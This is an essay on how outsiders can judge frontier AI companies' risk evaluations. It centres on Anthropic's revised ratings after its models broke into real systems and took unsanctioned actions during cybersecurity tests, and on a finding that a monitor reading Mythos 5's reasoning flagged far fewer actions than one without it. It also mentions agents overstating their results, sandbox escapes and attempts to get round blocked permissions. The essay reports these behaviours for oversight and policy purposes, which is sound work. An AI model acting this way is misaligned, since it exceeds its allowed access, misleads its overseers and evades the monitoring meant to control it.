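Anthropic was more confident in its February rating than a full reading of its own transcripts would have justified. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, and Anthropic didn't know this when it gave the rating. The higher estimate in August doesn't by itself mean that the earlier one was a mistake, because a reasonable estimate should change when new evidence arrives. The August report also covers more capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, so the two ratings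 don't describe quite the same risk.

Readers can't tell how large the revision was. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the incidents made Anthropic think the danger was ten times as likely. If the words meant 1% and 2%, its estimate only doubled. No catastrophe has occurred that could show which rating was closer, and nobody could later score a series of such ratings, because they are words instead of numbers.

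The August rating came before Anthropic had finished studying the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. Anthropic also tested part of the monitoring that the risk report describes as a protection. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, the reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning.

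These findings weaken the part of the August argument that relies on safeguards catching a misaligned model. Other safeguards worked better. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on the public version would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth.

Outside review wouldn't necessarily have exposed the gap in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. A review limited to that document can't find an intrusion the company overlooked. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff to examine the incidents.

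Anthropic still rated the risk as "low" in November, when it released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, although he regards such ratings as judgement calls. The model's card includes tests of impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful software packages. These tests should help the company catch a repeat of the summer's incidents, but they are less likely to reveal failures in situations nobody has tried.

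### An incomplete record

A handful of incidents can show that a report missed something but are a poor basis for estimating how often reports fail. The number found also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. The company later scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious.

The incidents also can't be used to estimate how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. In Anthropic's first search, six runs out of 141,000 involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. In the UK test of Mythos 5, about one run in five involved unsanctioned actions. The UK runs combined a live connection with an unsolvable task, which most of Anthropic's runs may not have done. All of these runs were cybersecurity tests in which the models were told to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic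 thinks such behaviour is unlikely when people use Claude for other work.

Successful predictions are harder to see than failed ones. If a test correctly forecasts 40 harmful answers per 100,000 and the company responds with a filter that stops 90% of them, users will see only 4. The forecast will seem wrong by a factor of ten unless the company also counts what the model wrote before the filter acted. If a company shelves a model because of its test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out what that model would have done in use. Failures that tests catch therefore tend to go unrecorded, which makes testing look worse than it is, although harm that nobody notices has the opposite effect.

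## What would make the results informative to outsiders

Many faults in evaluation reports come from what companies leave undecided before testing and what they leave out afterwards, and companies could change both with their next model. Other faults would remain. Anthropic did not notice a break-in logged in its own test records for seven months, so no publishing rule could have informed readers sooner.

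### Results that would change the decision

A company can state before testing which results would lead it to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Readers would then know that the tests could have counted against the model, which they usually can't tell now.

Suppose 12 experts rate a model's help with planning a biological weapon, and the company announces that it will treat the threshold as crossed if three or more of them give the top rating of 4. A reader might guess that each expert would give a 4 with a probability of 40% if the model really is above the threshold, and 5% if it is below. Then

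P(fewer than three 4s | below the threshold) ≈ 98%

P(fewer than three 4s | above the threshold) ≈ 8%

The likelihood ratio is about 12, so a pass should lower the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 2%. The 40% and 5% are guesses, and other readers can use their own. Without the announced rule, readers could not calculate a ratio, because the company might have found reasons to discount five or even nine 4s.

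A fixed rule can be wrong, as one based on troubleshooting scores would probably have been in 2025. A company can leave room for judgement by promising to explain publicly whenever it overrides a warning triggered by the rule. A company could also choose a rule that its model is sure to pass, or a task that has little to do with weapons. Announcing the rule doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders object before the release.

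### A registered list of tests

Advance registration is the remedy for selective reporting. Before testing, the company submits a list that it can't later edit, giving every planned test and its model version, number of attempts and scorer. Readers can then see which results are missing. In the earlier example, three passes lowered the risk from 20% to 3.5% if the company had named the tests in advance, but only to 19% if it had picked those three from ten.

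Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that weren't registered before they enrolled patients. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Trials also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

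Somebody also has to compare the results with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 clinical trials in five leading journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes without discrepancy.

AI companies often change their tests in response to what they find, and they should. A registry can allow this if the company labels later tests as additions. But a public list of planned tests could tell the people training the model what to prepare it for. To avoid this, a company can first publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing any word would change the code, so when the company releases the plan with the results, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the plan is the same. The company could still register several plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so someone has to count how many codes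 it registered.

Registration doesn't make a weak test stronger, and the company would still have to report separately how often it used the same tests to guide training.

### Transcripts and sample questions

A score doesn't show whether the model gave up early, whether its tools worked, or whether the grader was right. Readers can check these things if they have transcripts. If a broken tool affects 10% of runs, 30 randomly chosen transcripts will include at least one of those runs 96% of the time. For a fault that affects 1% of runs, the figure is 26%. Neither figure applies if the company picks the transcripts, so an outsider should select them at random.

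Security is a strong objection to publishing transcripts of biology tests, because a transcript of an expert successfully planning an attack would help attackers. The objection is much weaker for tests of whether a model deceives its user or cheats on coding tasks, so companies could start by publishing those transcripts. For dangerous material, an outside body can read the transcripts and vouch for the scores, as the STREAM checklist already allows.

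Published questions may end up in the next model's training data, but companies can limit this contamination by publishing only a few at a time. If a company published two questions from a 60-question test with each release, 40 would still be unpublished after ten releases. Companies can also publish a test's questions when they retire it. Transcripts of behavioural tests are harder to publish safely, because later models could learn from them what a test looks like. Filtering the transcripts out of training data would help, but outsiders can't easily check that developers have done it.

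Companies also worry about trade secrets, since the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability may be useful to a rival. METR faced a similar problem when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Cotra, METR's report explained the methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She works at METR, so she may be too generous, but the example suggests that a report can omit a lot and still let readers form their own view.

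### Forecasts that outsiders can score

OpenAI's replays of real conversations show that a company can forecast some of a model's behaviour and then check the forecast. Companies could include such forecasts in their evaluation reports. For example, a company might say with 80% confidence that in 4 to 25 of every 100,000 coding sessions, agents will seriously overstate what they achieved, and name the scorer that will count the cases.

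If a company gives an 80% range for each of ten rates it predicts, about eight of the ranges should contain the observed rate. If only four do, the company was very probably overconfident, because well-calibrated ranges with independent errors would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

Forecasts help connect test scores to behaviour in use, a link that is otherwise missing. They require the company to monitor real use, which raises privacy problems, and an outsider would have to check a sample of the company's counts. Forecasts can't directly test a claim about catastrophes, which should be too rare to count. A company could instead forecast possible early signs, such as how often agents try to get round a blocked permission.

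### Companies testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. It also found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude overall.

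Like other outside testers, a rival can use tests the developer hasn't seen, and it has little reason to flatter the model. The exercise also ran the same tests on models from two developers, which a company can't do if it tests only its own. But each company had built its tests around its own models, so some differences in the results may come from unfamiliar tools or formats. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how its developer trained it.

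Two companies that regularly test each other's models might learn to go easy on each other or to retaliate. With four companies, three rivals could test each model, and an unusually lenient or harsh report would stand out. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for a larger arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release.

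### More evidence or better arguments

Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too imprecise to audit. In September 2026 she argued that the first need is much more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and how companies manage it. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for ways to test them, and then to publish as much of the evidence as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

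She expects publication to help companies as well as the public. Developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents, because sharing details privately with competitors has proved very difficult. Publication would also involve scientists outside the companies, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from moving fast. And it would let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

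*total research transparency would be nice* discusses the more radical idea of letting anyone see whatever an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. That would make it much easier to decide on rules and enforce them, but it would also give everyone the methods for building the most capable models.

The main alternative is to ask companies for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. An auditor can then look for the weakest step. Graded audits of whole companies, which have been proposed, would give auditors the access they need to do so.

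Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* objects to making safety cases the main thing companies publish, because an author who has to argue that a system is safe has a reason to write as an advocate. Redwood prefers a risk report that gathers the relevant evidence about how dangerous the situation is, including evidence unfavorable to the company.

The events of 2026 give each approach some support. METR could show how close Anthropic was to its threshold for faster AI research because the company had committed to a number, as a good safety case would require. But an auditor who only checked Anthropic's published claims would probably not have tested what its models do when given an impossible task on a real network, and an open-ended investigation had a better chance of finding out.

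For now, Cotra seems right to put publishing more evidence ahead of audits. An audit can't reach a clear verdict on a vague claim, and companies can publish more evidence before anyone agrees on what a proper safety case looks like. But if a company has already set a definite threshold, there is no reason to delay an audit.

### What Evaluation Cards can show

Even the results companies publish are scattered across system cards, leaderboards and blog posts. Evaluation Cards, a public tool that Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models in one place. It shows whether the settings needed to repeat a test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

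The tool shows researchers exactly which settings are undocumented and gives policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It builds on existing data, so companies don't have to fill in another form.

The completeness score is the share of a 28-field template that is filled in. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or about three fields. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Registration isn't routine, though the tool's sources may miss some plans.

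Reuel and colleagues warn that the completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". As with the STREAM checklist, a bad test can get full marks, so a regulator shouldn't treat a complete card as a sign of good testing. The tool gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

### What the law requires

The rules that matter most for these reports come from California, New York and the European Union. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's. The EU's AI Act sets the duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet them. Companies may choose another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

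| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What a company must publish | Its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | Under the code, summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
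| What it may leave out | What it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Who checks | The attorney general can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | The EU's AI Office |
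| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main state duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York adopted California's size thresholds but requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

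Both states let a company publish the required summaries as part of a system card. Neither expressly requires the company to list every test, say what result would change its decision, or include a sample question. A company could therefore comply by publishing a report that still has most of the faults described here.

The laws help in other ways. A company that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Hiding a failed test might break that rule, but the attorney general would have to learn about the test to enforce it. California protects staff who work on these risks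 if they report a violation.

Both states count a loss of control as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 may therefore not have qualified, although readers learned more about its models from them than from many test scores. New York's new office could add reporting duties by regulation.

Nobody routinely checks the test results in either state. California has passed a law creating government-approved auditors, but according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), no company has to use them. In September, the governor asked state agencies to submit recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says the state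 needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

The EU has more power over companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, the EU has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. It can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Under the code, the AI Office also receives evidence that the public rarely sees, including random samples from the evaluations and the conditions under which the company's safety justification would no longer hold.

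The office has limited staff for this work, with 36 people in its model evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of that summer's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

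The United States has no equivalent federal inspector for frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would require companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Rubio-Licht argues that such evaluators need leverage, such as a rule that companies must fix or withhold any model that fails. A standards body could start with the cheaper remedies, keeping the register of planned tests and drawing the random transcripts.

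### A claim that a reader could check

Evaluation reports often conclude with something like "the model remains below our threshold". A checkable version is longer. All the details in this one are invented:

> We judge that this model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. On October 1, before testing began, we registered seven tests with an outside body. We said we would change our judgement if three or more of 12 experts rated the model's help 4 out of 4, or if teams without a specialist did as well as teams with one. We ran all seven tests on the final model with its refusals removed. One expert gave it a 4. Teams with a specialist scored 1.1 points higher out of 10 than teams without one (95% interval 0.3 to 1.9). The model exceeded our warning thresholds on two automated tests, which we had said wouldn't settle the question alone. The outside body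 read all 12 experts' transcripts and agreed with the ratings. We are publishing two transcripts, which it chose at random, with dangerous details blacked out. We put the chance that our judgement is wrong at 10%. The judgement expires on April 1, or earlier if we train the model further or give it new tools.

A reader can compare the report with the registered plan, count the results and see that neither condition for changing the judgement was met. Anyone who thinks the limit of three experts is too lax, or 12 experts too few, can say so and recalculate. The 10% figure is hard to check from one model, but if the company gives such numbers for many judgements, outsiders can eventually compare them with later evidence.

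Readers would still have to decide whether the team exercise resembles developing a weapon, and a sample transcript would help only a little. They would also have to trust the outside body. The company would need to choose its tests and limits before seeing any results, so it couldn't add this paragraph to a finished report.
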